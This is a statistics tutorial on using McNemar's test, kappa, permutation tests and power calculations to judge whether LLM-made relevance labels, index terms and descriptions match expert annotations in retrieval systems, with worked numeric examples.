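# Paired significance tests for comparing LLM and expert annotations in retrieval

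## What is compared, and what "matching an expert" can mean

A retrieval system, such as a library catalogue, medical literature database or web search engine, takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents, datasets or images from a collection. Many of these systems rely on annotations, which are labels, index terms or written descriptions that someone attaches to items so that others can find them or judge their relevance. People trained in the subject or in the labelling task have traditionally done this work, which is slow and expensive. Researchers are now testing whether large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to written instructions, can do it instead.

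A common check is to score LLM and expert annotations on the same items and then run a paired significance test, such as McNemar's. "Matching an expert" can mean at least four things, and a non-significant difference does not by itself establish any of them, although researchers often conclude from it that the LLM matches the expert.

### Three kinds of annotation

A relevance judgment is a label for whether, or how far, a document answers a query. Engineers use these judgments to score search systems. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test collection (a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance judgments) built from 14,469 normative acts of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Between them, four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. One query was "regimento interno" (rules of procedure). The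 rules themselves are plainly relevant, but auditors may reasonably disagree about whether an act that amends them is relevant or only partially relevant.

An index term is a word or phrase from a fixed vocabulary. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, gives the example of an article about "heart attacks" in the medical database MEDLINE. If the article has the heading "Myocardial Infarction", a search for that heading will find it even when the title and abstract never use the phrase. The US National Library of Medicine's automatic indexing software gave a cancer editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" the headings "Football" and "Athletic Performance" but no cancer heading, so the editorial appears in searches about football but not in heading searches about cancer. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical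 Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, trace this software from a rule-based tool in 2002 to a specialised neural network, which is not an LLM, in 2024.

A written description is free text, such as a summary, an image caption or a dataset abstract. Records in the Brazilian collection have a field for a short summary, which a search system can index along with the full text. One keyword-search system found 38% of the relevant documents in its top ten results with the summaries included, and 34% without them. The summary is missing from 7,191 documents, almost half the collection. An LLM could write the missing summaries, and search results would then depend partly on them.

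The main attraction of LLM annotation is its lower cost. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) reports that 17 specialists at the German National Library of Science and Technology assign subject terms in a catalogue that grows by around 15,000 titles a month. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of LLM relevance labels at Microsoft's search engine Bing at a twentieth of the cost of labels from typical crowd workers. Labels from Microsoft employees cost eight times as much as the crowd workers' labels.

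The people called "experts" in this literature vary widely. The Brazilian auditors help to curate the documents that they judged. In the genomics database Gemma, trained undergraduate research assistants assign the terms under written guidelines (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026, *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*). Matching one group is therefore only weak evidence of matching the other.

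### Four meanings of a match

Suppose an expert and an LLM each judge the same ten documents for one query. The person who typed the query provides the reference, meaning the answers that count as correct.

| Document | Expert | LLM | Reference | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | relevant | relevant | relevant | both |
| 4 | relevant | not relevant | relevant | expert only |
| 5 | relevant | not relevant | not relevant | LLM only |
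| 6 | not relevant | relevant | relevant | LLM only |
| 7 | not relevant | relevant | not relevant | expert only |
| 8, 9, 10 | not relevant | not relevant | not relevant | both |

The strictest claim is that the LLM gives each item the same label as the expert. This fails here because they agree on only six documents out of ten. Even that figure overstates their agreement, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who each independently marked a random 5% of documents as relevant would agree on about 90% of documents, nearly always on "not relevant".

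Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. In the ten-document example, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

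A second claim is that the LLM uses each label as often as the expert does. This holds in the example, where both call five documents relevant. Matching frequencies do not imply agreement on individual documents, however. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the LLMs that Fernandes and colleagues tested, graded 155 pairs "relevant", against 154 in a reference that averaged the auditors' grades. Yet on a scale from 0 to 2, its grades differed from the average human grade by 0.46 on a typical pair. The model also used "partially relevant" more often than the reference did, 237 times against 145.

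Matching an expert can also mean being equally accurate against a third reference. In the example, the expert and the LLM are each right on eight documents, but they get different documents wrong. Throughout, b is the number of items on which only the expert is right, and c is the number on which only the LLM is right. Both are 2 here, so the accuracy difference, (c − b)/n for n items, is zero.

A claim that an LLM is as accurate as an expert depends on the quality of the reference used to judge them. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues used feedback from the people who had run the searches, and found that employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers and the LLM was 28% more accurate. The LLM figure comes from the best prompt in a series of private experiments, so it may be somewhat too high. Without the searchers' feedback, the researchers could have seen where labellers disagreed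 but not who was right. Many studies have no such third source and use the expert's own labels as the reference, which makes the expert right by definition. But those labels can be wrong. Rogic and colleagues corrected Gemma's annotations for 247 experiments after checking them against an LLM's output.

The choice of reference can also change a ranking. *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Kluge and Kähler, 2025) describes an LLM system that came fourth on the quantitative measures in a contest on library subject terms, but first when subject indexing experts assessed its suggestions.

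Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked several models to judge the relevance of Wikipedia articles. In one collection, the small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged 90% of the relevant articles but only 30% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 57% and 81%, respectively. Either model could have the higher accuracy, depending on the share of relevant articles in the sample.

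The fourth claim concerns what happens when somebody uses the annotations. With relevance judgments, the usual question is whether they put competing search systems in the same order. Suppose that system A returns documents 1 to 5 from the table and system B returns documents 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. By the expert's labels, A has five relevant results and B three. By the LLM's labels, A has three and B five. A company would pick a different system depending on whose labels it used, even though the two annotators are equally accurate and use each label equally often. (By the reference, the systems are tied.)

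The reverse happened in the Brazilian study, where the model sabiazinho-4 graded documents much more generously than the auditors did, with an average error of about 0.65. Yet when the researchers ranked fifteen search systems by how high the first relevant result appeared, its labels gave almost the same order as the human reference, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94 (1 means identical orders). DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest errors on individual pairs, but its tau was only 0.83 to 0.85. The ranking was also less stable under other measures.

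High correlations of this kind can come from very poor labels. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) kept an initial set of 256 human judgments and filled in the rest automatically. One baseline labeled every remaining document non-relevant. Its agreement with the human labels was worse than chance, at −0.34 on a measure similar to kappa. Its ranking of search systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the human-based ranking when the researchers scored the top 50 results by precision or recall.

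When the annotations are index terms or written descriptions, they change what the system returns. For instance, reviewers of medical evidence often use a standard filter that removes animal studies based on their index terms. *Still a filtering failure* cites an earlier evaluation, which found that the filter wrongly removed human studies at nearly seven times the usual rate when an older algorithm, rather than human indexers, had supplied the terms.

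A simple score for this kind of use is Hit@k, which records whether the wanted item appears among the first k search results. Suppose a dataset comes fourth in the results when the index holds the expert's description and seventh when it holds the LLM's. Both descriptions score a hit at k = 10, but only the expert's does at k = 5. Averaging Hit@k over many queries gives the share that succeed. The choice of k can determine whether two sets of descriptions appear to match.

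### Testing a difference on the same items

Hit@k scores each query as a hit or a miss, so it suits a paired design, in which researchers score the LLM and expert conditions on the same queries. Suppose they run 200 queries once against expert descriptions and once against LLM descriptions. Both conditions succeed on 150 queries and both fail on 30. On the other 20, called discordant pairs, only one condition succeeds, the expert condition on 12 and the LLM condition on 8. Accuracy is 81% for the expert condition and 79% for the LLM condition, a difference (LLM minus expert) of −2 percentage points.

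Using the same queries makes that estimate more precise. Some queries are hard whatever the description, and a fresh sample for the LLM might contain more of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the gain from pairing to removing this shared difficulty. In the example, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) is about 2.2 points. It would be about 4.0 with two separate sets of 200 queries and the same success rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance, provided the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together.

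The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here usually that the two conditions would do equally well over the whole population of queries. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. For the 200 queries it is about 0.50, meaning that if there were no real difference, the 20 discordant pairs would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below 0.05, a cut-off called the significance level.

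Paired significance tests can produce two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when there is no difference, and the significance level limits how often this happens in the long run. A type II error is failing to reject it when there is a difference. Type II errors are more worrying for someone who wants to replace experts, because they can lead that person to adopt worse annotations, believing that nothing has changed.

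Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. If a study has 80% power for a difference of five points, about 80 out of 100 such studies would detect a true difference of that size. Even so, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that when two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is a 32% chance that only one will find a significant result.

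A confidence interval gives a range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and its assumptions held, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. For the 200 queries, the interval runs from about −6.4 to +2.4 points, a range that the p-value of 0.50 does not show. The LLM descriptions could be slightly better than the expert ones, or they could lead to six fewer successful queries in every hundred.

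A large p-value is weak support for a match because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, data that fit the null hypothesis also fit many other hypotheses. An equivalence test is better suited to the claim, since it starts by assuming a difference too large to ignore and tests whether the data rule that out. The confusion is widespread. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, from students to statisticians.

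### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether LLM annotations match expert ones. The mathematics of the paired test determines how large a difference the test could miss with a given number of items. Some studies score annotations item by item against a reference to assess the accuracy of individual labels. Other researchers replace human descriptions with LLM descriptions in a search index, keep the rest of the system fixed, and count how often it still finds the wanted item. Researchers who study whole test collections check whether LLM relevance judgments rank competing search systems in the same order as expert judgments do.

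Agreement among human experts provides a baseline for judging how well LLMs agree with them. The four Brazilian auditors who judged the same documents were unanimous on 54% of the query-document pairs. On 18% of the pairs, at least one auditor chose "irrelevant" and another chose "relevant". Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between pairs of auditors and from 0.32 to 0.53 between an auditor and an LLM. On individual labels, every LLM therefore agreed less with each auditor than the auditors did with one another.

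## How McNemar's test works on paired results

McNemar's test compares two success rates measured on the same items. The usual test for two proportions assumes separate samples, so it gives the wrong standard error when both rates come from the same set of queries. McNemar (1947) presented two formulas for this situation in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* and pointed out that one has a chi-squared equivalent.

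Suppose researchers run the same 200 queries on two indexes, one of expert-written dataset descriptions and one of LLM-written descriptions. A query succeeds if the target dataset appears in the first ten results.

| | LLM description succeeds | LLM description fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert description succeeds | 130 | 22 (b) | 152 |
| Expert description fails | 14 (c) | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

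The expert descriptions succeed on 76% of the queries and the LLM descriptions on 72%, an accuracy difference of −4 percentage points. Of the 36 discordant pairs, only the expert description succeeds in 22 and only the LLM description succeeds in 14.

### Why only the disagreements count

For a query drawn at random from the population, the expert description succeeds with probability P(both) + P(expert only), and the LLM description succeeds with probability P(both) + P(LLM only). Both sums include P(both), so the two accuracies are equal exactly when P(expert only) = P(LLM only).

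When only one description succeeds on a query, the chance that it is the expert's is P(expert only) / (P(expert only) + P(LLM only)). Under the null hypothesis, the two probabilities are equal, so this chance is 1/2. If the queries are also independent of one another, b follows a Binomial(b + c, 1/2) distribution, like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, one for each discordant pair.

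In the example, 36 tosses of a fair coin give an expected 18 heads, with a standard deviation of √36/2, or 3. The observed 22 heads is four more than expected, or 1.33 standard deviations, which is not unusual.

This calculation leaves out the 164 queries on which both descriptions succeed or both fail. Adding 2,000 queries on which both succeed would therefore leave the p-value unchanged but shrink the accuracy difference from −4 points to −0.4. The p-value alone does not measure the size of the difference.

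Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this property in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They test whether LLMs lose accuracy when compressed to run more cheaply, and they recommend leaving out questions on which the original and compressed models are unlikely to differ. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had scores that never changed over ten slightly randomised runs of the original model. Leaving those out still kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between that model and a heavily compressed version. This saves computing time, but accuracy on the remaining questions no longer describes the original benchmark.

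Two comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) show how much the p-value depends on the number of disagreements. Both are between neighbouring models in a ranking based on those same 12,032 questions. In the first, 32 questions favoured one model and 20 the other, a lead of 12 with a p-value of 0.096. In the second, the counts were 1,449 and 1,439, a lead of 10 with a p-value of 0.85. Both accuracy gaps are about 0.1 percentage points, but the p-values differ because a lead of 12 is fairly large for 52 coin tosses, while a lead of 10 is tiny for 2,888.

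### Four ways to calculate the p-value

The standard, or asymptotic, version replaces the binomial distribution with a smooth normal curve. Dividing the distance between b and its expected value by the standard deviation gives (b − c)/√(b + c). The square of this is the usual test statistic:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 14)² / 36 = 1.78

Under the null hypothesis the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

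Since b can only be a whole number, some researchers apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. The statistic becomes (8 − 1)²/36, or 1.36, and the p-value rises to 0.24.

The exact version uses binomial probabilities instead of the approximation. The probability of 14 or fewer heads in 36 tosses is 0.1215, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.24. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of getting exactly the observed split, 0.055, from this value to give 0.19.

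None of these p-values is close to 0.05, so the choice of version hardly matters here. It would matter if the split were 24 to 12. The standard and mid-p versions would then give 0.046 and 0.047, but the exact and continuity-corrected versions would give 0.065 and 0.067.

The exact version is conservative because its p-value changes in large steps from one possible split to the next. With 36 discordant pairs, the p-value drops from 0.065 for a 24–12 split to 0.029 for a 25–11 split, so testing at the 0.05 level gives a type I error rate of only 2.9%. The standard and mid-p versions also reject the null hypothesis at 24–12, which raises the rate to 6.5% when there are exactly 36 discordant pairs. But the number of discordant pairs varies from sample to sample, and rates above and below 5% tend to average out.

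Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated type I error rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a significance level of 5%, the exact version's error rate averaged only 2.0%. The standard version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%. Kotawala simulated larger samples of 500 items and set the true difference so that the standard formula predicted 80% power.

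| Version | p, 200 queries (22 to 14) | Average type I error, up to 100 pairs (Fagerland and colleagues) | Median power, 500 items (Kotawala) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chi-squared | 0.18 | 4.3% | 79% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.24 | 1.9% | 76% |
| Exact | 0.24 | 2.0% | 76% |
| Mid-p | 0.19 | 3.5% | 79% |

In Kotawala's simulations, every version of the test had a type I error rate within 1.1 points of 5%. These results may look more reassuring than those of Fagerland and colleagues partly because Kotawala's samples were at least five times as large, and because Fagerland and colleagues included many scenarios with success rates near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare. Even with 500 items, the exact and continuity-corrected versions had about three points less power than the others in the median setting. In the worst setting, their power fell more than ten points short of the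 80% target, compared with five or six points for the standard and mid-p versions.

Whether a difference is significant can depend on the version of the test in very large samples too. Kotawala compared two LLMs, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points in accuracy. The standard version gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054, so only the standard result is significant at the 5% level, although the evidence is practically the same. In six other close comparisons, none of the versions Kotawala tried gave a significant difference.

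Researchers have not settled on one version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing LLM results. The library uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction when there are more. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which is about assigning subject terms automatically, uses the standard version and switches to mid-p below 20 discordant pairs. For the 200 queries, the library's rule gives a p-value of 0.24 and the indexing paper's rule gives 0.18.

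Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions in all situations because of their low power. Their advice is especially relevant to researchers who hope to show that an LLM matches an expert, because a test with low power is more likely to miss a real difference and report "no significant difference." The mid-p version is a sensible default. Researchers should choose a version before seeing the results, and publish b and c so that readers can calculate the others.

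### Estimating the size of the difference

The same four counts also give a confidence interval. The standard error of the accuracy difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(36 − 64/200) / 200 = 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −4 gives a 95% interval from −9.9 to +1.9 points. LLM descriptions might therefore lose almost ten successful queries in every hundred, or gain almost two.

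If the two success rates came from separate sets of 200 queries, the standard error would be √(0.76 × 0.24/200 + 0.72 × 0.28/200), or 4.4 points, and the interval would run from −12.6 to +4.6. Pairing can reduce the standard error more when two conditions rarely disagree. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two models are each right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large, and real losses of accuracy would look like noise.

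The simple interval is unreliable in small samples. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, tested it on 9,100 combinations of sample size and true success rates, with 10 to 100 items. On average, the intervals contained the true difference 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

The simple formula can be particularly misleading for claims of a match. If both descriptions succeed on all of 54 queries, there are no discordant pairs, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0. This wrongly implies that 54 queries are enough to rule out even the smallest difference. A better method that Newcombe recommends gives an interval from −6.6 to +6.6 points. For the 200-query table, the same method gives about −9.9 to +2.0 points, so the simple formula is adequate there.

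### Testing in one direction

All the p-values so far are two-sided, so they count uneven splits in favour of either condition. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test instead, because they only want to know whether a compressed model has become worse. Their p-value is the probability of b or more heads in b + c fair tosses, where b is the number of questions that only the original model gets right. For the 200 queries, the chance of 22 or more heads in 36 tosses is 0.12, half the two-sided exact value.

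They applied this test to Llama-3.1 8B after storing part of its working memory at lower precision. Over 25,282 questions, the original alone was right on 1,241 and the altered version alone on 1,042. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the p-value was 0.00002. They also ran the unaltered model on different hardware, which should make no difference in principle but can change some answers through rounding errors. The counts were then 327 and 363, and the one-sided p-value was 0.92. The p-value was this high because the second run did slightly better and the test checks only for a drop in accuracy, so it does not show that the two runs were nearly identical.

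A one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers choose the direction before seeing the data and would treat an improvement the same as no difference. A library might reasonably use one if it plans to adopt LLM descriptions unless they make searches worse. The test then has more power than a two-sided test to detect a decline in search results.

Choosing the direction of the test after seeing the data is not legitimate, because a researcher who always tests in the direction the data favor, and rejects at 0.05, will make a type I error up to 10% of the time. Testing in the wrong direction is also misleading. If the library tested whether the LLM descriptions were better, the 200 queries would give a p-value of 0.93, and the library could not conclude from it whether they were worse.

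A non-significant one-sided result is still not evidence of a match, because the null hypothesis is still that the accuracies are equal.

### Raw labels and correct labels

In a search experiment, each query either finds the wanted dataset or does not, but a relevance label can be judged right or wrong only by comparing it with a reference. If McNemar's test is run on two annotators' raw labels, it tests whether they mark items "relevant" at different rates, rather than whether one is more accurate.

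Suppose that an expert and an LLM each label 200 documents, and each calls 100 of them relevant.

| | LLM: relevant | LLM: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: relevant | 50 | 50 |
| Expert: not relevant | 50 | 50 |

Both disagreement counts are 50, so the p-value is 1. Yet the annotators agree on only half the documents, and kappa is 0, so the LLM's labels could be random. McNemar's test on raw labels checks only whether both annotators use "relevant" equally often.

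UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error* gives a table in which two radiologists examine 200 x-rays and each call five abnormal, with no overlap. They agree on 95% of the x-rays, but kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agree slightly less than expected by chance. McNemar's test on the same labels gives a p-value of 1. UPEI's *measures of association part 2 the kappa statistic* explains that the two calculations differ because McNemar's test uses the cells where the raters disagree and kappa uses the cells where they agree.

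McNemar's test can give opposite results for raw labels and for accuracy. Suppose the expert in the 200-document example is right about every document, so the LLM is right about only 100. In a table of correct and incorrect labels, b is 100 and c is 0, and the p-value is far below 0.001. Applying the test to the raw labels for the same documents gives a p-value of 1.

A significant result on raw labels can be just as misleading. Suppose 40 documents are relevant according to the LLM alone and 10 according to the expert alone. The p-value is below 0.001, but if the 40 documents really are relevant, the expert missed them. *McNemar χ2 test revisited* makes a similar point about medical examinations. If a new examination detects more disease than the one doctors use as the standard, the extra cases look like false alarms. The paper therefore calls for an independent reference when comparing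 the accuracy of two examinations.

If the expert's own labels serve as the reference, c is always zero and b is the number of disagreements. Six disagreements are enough to give an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. The test will therefore reject equal accuracy for almost any LLM, even a very good one, because of the choice of reference.

Equal counts mean something different when they come from a table of correct and incorrect results. Suppose 200 searches give b = c = 50, so the expert description alone succeeds on 50 queries and the LLM description alone on another 50. The two are equally accurate in this sample, but replacing one with the other would change the outcome of half the searches, 50 of them from success to failure. If those new failures were concentrated in one subject, people working in that field would have good reason to object, even though average accuracy had not changed.

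The sample also would not show that the accuracies are equal in the wider population. The standard error is 5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.8 to +9.8. In practice, equally accurate systems do sometimes disagree on many items. In Kotawala's data, the two models with counts of 1,449 and 1,439 were each right on about 61.5% of the questions, yet only one of the two was right on 24% of the questions.

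### Graded scores

Many measures of search quality are not simply right or wrong. Reciprocal rank, for instance, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. Suppose that four queries give these results:

| Query | Position with expert description | Position with LLM description | Difference in reciprocal rank (LLM minus expert) |
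|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | +0.10 |

The average difference is −0.24, in favour of the expert. To use McNemar's test, researchers could score each query as a hit or a miss based on success within the first five results. But the LLM would then succeed on all four queries and the expert on only three, so the difference would favour the LLM instead.

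A permutation test keeps the full scores. Its null hypothesis is that the two conditions are interchangeable on each query, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Four queries allow 16 combinations of signs. In four of them, the average is at least as far from zero as the observed −0.24, so the p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. Larger query sets can have too many combinations to list, so the *evalci* library lists them all for up to 12 items and takes a random sample beyond that.

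McNemar's exact test is a special case of this procedure. When scores are only 0 or 1, concordant pairs have a difference of zero, so changing the sign has no effect. That leaves only the discordant pairs, each equally likely to favour either condition. Kübler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same right-or-wrong data, and the p-values differed by less than 0.001.

The permutation test can be much more sensitive on graded scores. Kübler and colleagues scored answers from Llama-3.1 8B by how much their wording overlapped with correct answers. The average score fell from 59.2% to 55.3% in a heavily compressed version, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. The p-value was 0.042 when the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong, and 0.023 when they counted only which version scored higher on each question. Converting graded scores to right or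 wrong may therefore hide a loss that the original scores would reveal.

Another option is the paired bootstrap, which Kotawala recommends for graded scores. The researcher samples queries from the original set with replacement, keeping both scores for each query together, and calculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the result is significant if the middle 95% of these averages excludes zero. This range is also a confidence interval for the difference, which is an advantage of the bootstrap.

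Graded scores also arise when researchers run an LLM several times, since it may write a different description each time. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each item and apply the permutation test to the averages. Suppose researchers generate five sets of descriptions and run the 200 queries on each. Treating the 1,000 results as separate items would be a mistake, because if all five runs gave the same results, b and c would grow from 22 and 14 to 110 and 70, and the p-value would fall from 0.18 to 0.003 without any new information.

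### More than two labels

Relevance judgments often have three or more grades, as in the Brazilian collection. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to raw labels of this kind. Its null hypothesis is that the expert and the LLM use every label equally often. Suppose that they grade 200 query-document pairs as follows:

| | LLM: irrelevant | LLM: partial | LLM: relevant | Expert total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
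| Expert: irrelevant | 60 | 24 | 4 | 88 |
| Expert: partial | 8 | 20 | 10 | 38 |
| Expert: relevant | 4 | 22 | 48 | 74 |
| LLM total | 72 | 66 | 62 | 200 |

The LLM uses the middle grade 66 times and the expert 38 times. For the test, the researcher subtracts the LLM's total from the expert's for each grade, which gives 16, −28 and 12. These differences always add up to zero, so the researcher can leave out the last one.

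The remaining two differences form a vector d, and a matrix S describes how much they would vary by chance. Each diagonal entry of S is the number of items on which exactly one annotator used that label, here 40 for "irrelevant" and 64 for "partial". Each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of items on which one annotator used the first label and the other used the second, here −32. The test statistic, dᵀS⁻¹d, is 12.4. Comparing it with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of labels, gives a p-value of 0.002. With only two labels, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

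Merging grades to get a two-way table can hide such a pattern. Combining "partial" with "relevant" gives a p-value of 0.01 in McNemar's test, while combining it with "irrelevant" gives 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level. Both merged tables hide the LLM's preference for the middle grade, the clearest difference between the two annotators.

Like McNemar's test on raw labels, the Stuart–Maxwell test does not measure agreement on individual documents. If a separate reference is available, researchers can score each grade as right or wrong and use McNemar's test. They can also use a permutation test on each grade's distance from the reference, so that calling an irrelevant document "relevant" counts as a larger error than calling it "partially relevant".

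## Sample size and what a non-significant result leaves open

In the 200-query example, the success rate was 4 percentage points lower with LLM descriptions than with expert descriptions (p = 0.18). If the true loss over all the queries users might type is also 4 points, a test with 200 queries would detect it only about 27% of the time. The test would therefore find no significant difference about 73% of the time if the loss is real and 95% of the time if there is no loss, so that result does little to tell the two cases apart.

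### How many queries the test needs

Each query gets a score of −1 if only the expert description succeeds, +1 if only the LLM description succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The average score over the population of queries is the true accuracy difference, δ. The squared score is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other query, so its population average is the discordant share, d. The variance of a score is the average square minus the square of the average, or d − δ². With N independent queries, the standard error of the estimated difference is therefore √((d − δ²)/N).

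A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them clear the cut-off if it lies 0.84 standard errors closer to zero than the true difference does. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors from zero. Solving for N gives

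N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. With 18% discordance and a four-point loss, this is 7.85 × (0.18 − 0.0016)/0.0016, or about 875 queries. For 90% power, z_β rises to 1.28 and the study needs about 1,170.

With 200 queries, the standard error is 3.0 points, so a true loss of four points is 1.34 standard errors from zero. With 36 discordant pairs, significance requires a split of at least 24 to 12, which is an observed loss of six points. A study of this size will therefore detect a true four-point loss only if it overestimates the loss by at least half.

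The same relationship gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size has a stated power to detect. Since δ² is usually tiny compared with d, a good approximation for 80% power is

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(d/N)

For the 200 queries, this comes to 8.4 points, or 8.2 without the approximation. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend the simpler formula because it is slightly conservative and researchers can commit to it before running anything. The test can still detect a loss below the threshold, but it will often miss one. With 200 queries, it would miss a six-point loss almost half the time.

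The table shows roughly how many queries a study needs for 80% power.

| True difference | 10% discordant | 18% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 115 | 213 | 360 |
| 4 points | 480 | 875 | 1,460 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,520 | 5,880 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 14,120 | 23,540 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. These figures are for the standard version of McNemar's test. The mid-p version needs very few more queries, but the exact and continuity-corrected versions can need considerably more in small studies. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs are needed to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power. Averaged over 15 scenarios, the standard version needed 42 pairs, the mid-p version 43, the exact version 49 and the continuity-corrected version 50.

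### Why more disagreement lowers power

For a fixed accuracy difference, as in the table, a study needs more queries when the two conditions disagree more often, even though only the discordant pairs count. A four-point loss in 200 queries means that the expert description wins eight more discordant pairs than the LLM description. With 20 discordant pairs, the split is 14 to 6, which is fairly unusual for a fair coin. With 60, it is 34 to 26, which is not unusual. The power to detect a true four-point loss falls from about 44% with 10% discordance to 27% with 18% and 18% with 30%.

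If the proportion of discordant pairs that favour the expert stays the same instead, more disagreement raises the power. Doubling the counts in the example to 44 and 28 would double the loss to eight points and raise the power to 48%. Kübler and colleagues make the same distinction, and point out that the number of items a study needs to detect a given drop in accuracy depends on how often the two conditions disagree.

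Researchers rarely know the discordant share before the study. They can estimate it from a pilot or plan for a pessimistic case in which success with one description is unrelated to success with the other. With success rates of 76% and 72%, the discordant share would then be 0.76 × 0.28 + 0.24 × 0.72, or 39%, and the study would need about 1,880 queries. Using separate queries for the two conditions would require the same number in each group, because pairing does not reduce the sample size when the results are unrelated. With the actual discordance of 18%, pairing cuts the requirement by a factor of about 2.15, which happens to match the median saving Kotawala found across 40 comparisons of LLMs.

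Zhuang and colleagues could not tell whether their pilot was large enough to detect the largest difference it found. They compared four models with their compressed versions on four benchmarks, using 500 questions per benchmark, and the largest difference in accuracy was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable difference would be 4.0 points if the versions disagreed on 10% of questions, but 2.8 points if they disagreed on 5%. The researchers had not kept the results for individual questions, so they did not know the disagreement rate.

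Small subgroups make the problem worse. *PolyRoute* (2026) describes a benchmark with 322 test items in twelve languages, or about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the items in one language, a test at the stricter 1% significance level would need a gap of 34 points between them to have 80% power. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language. A library that tests 200 queries and reports "no significant difference" separately for law, medicine and history would have the same problem.

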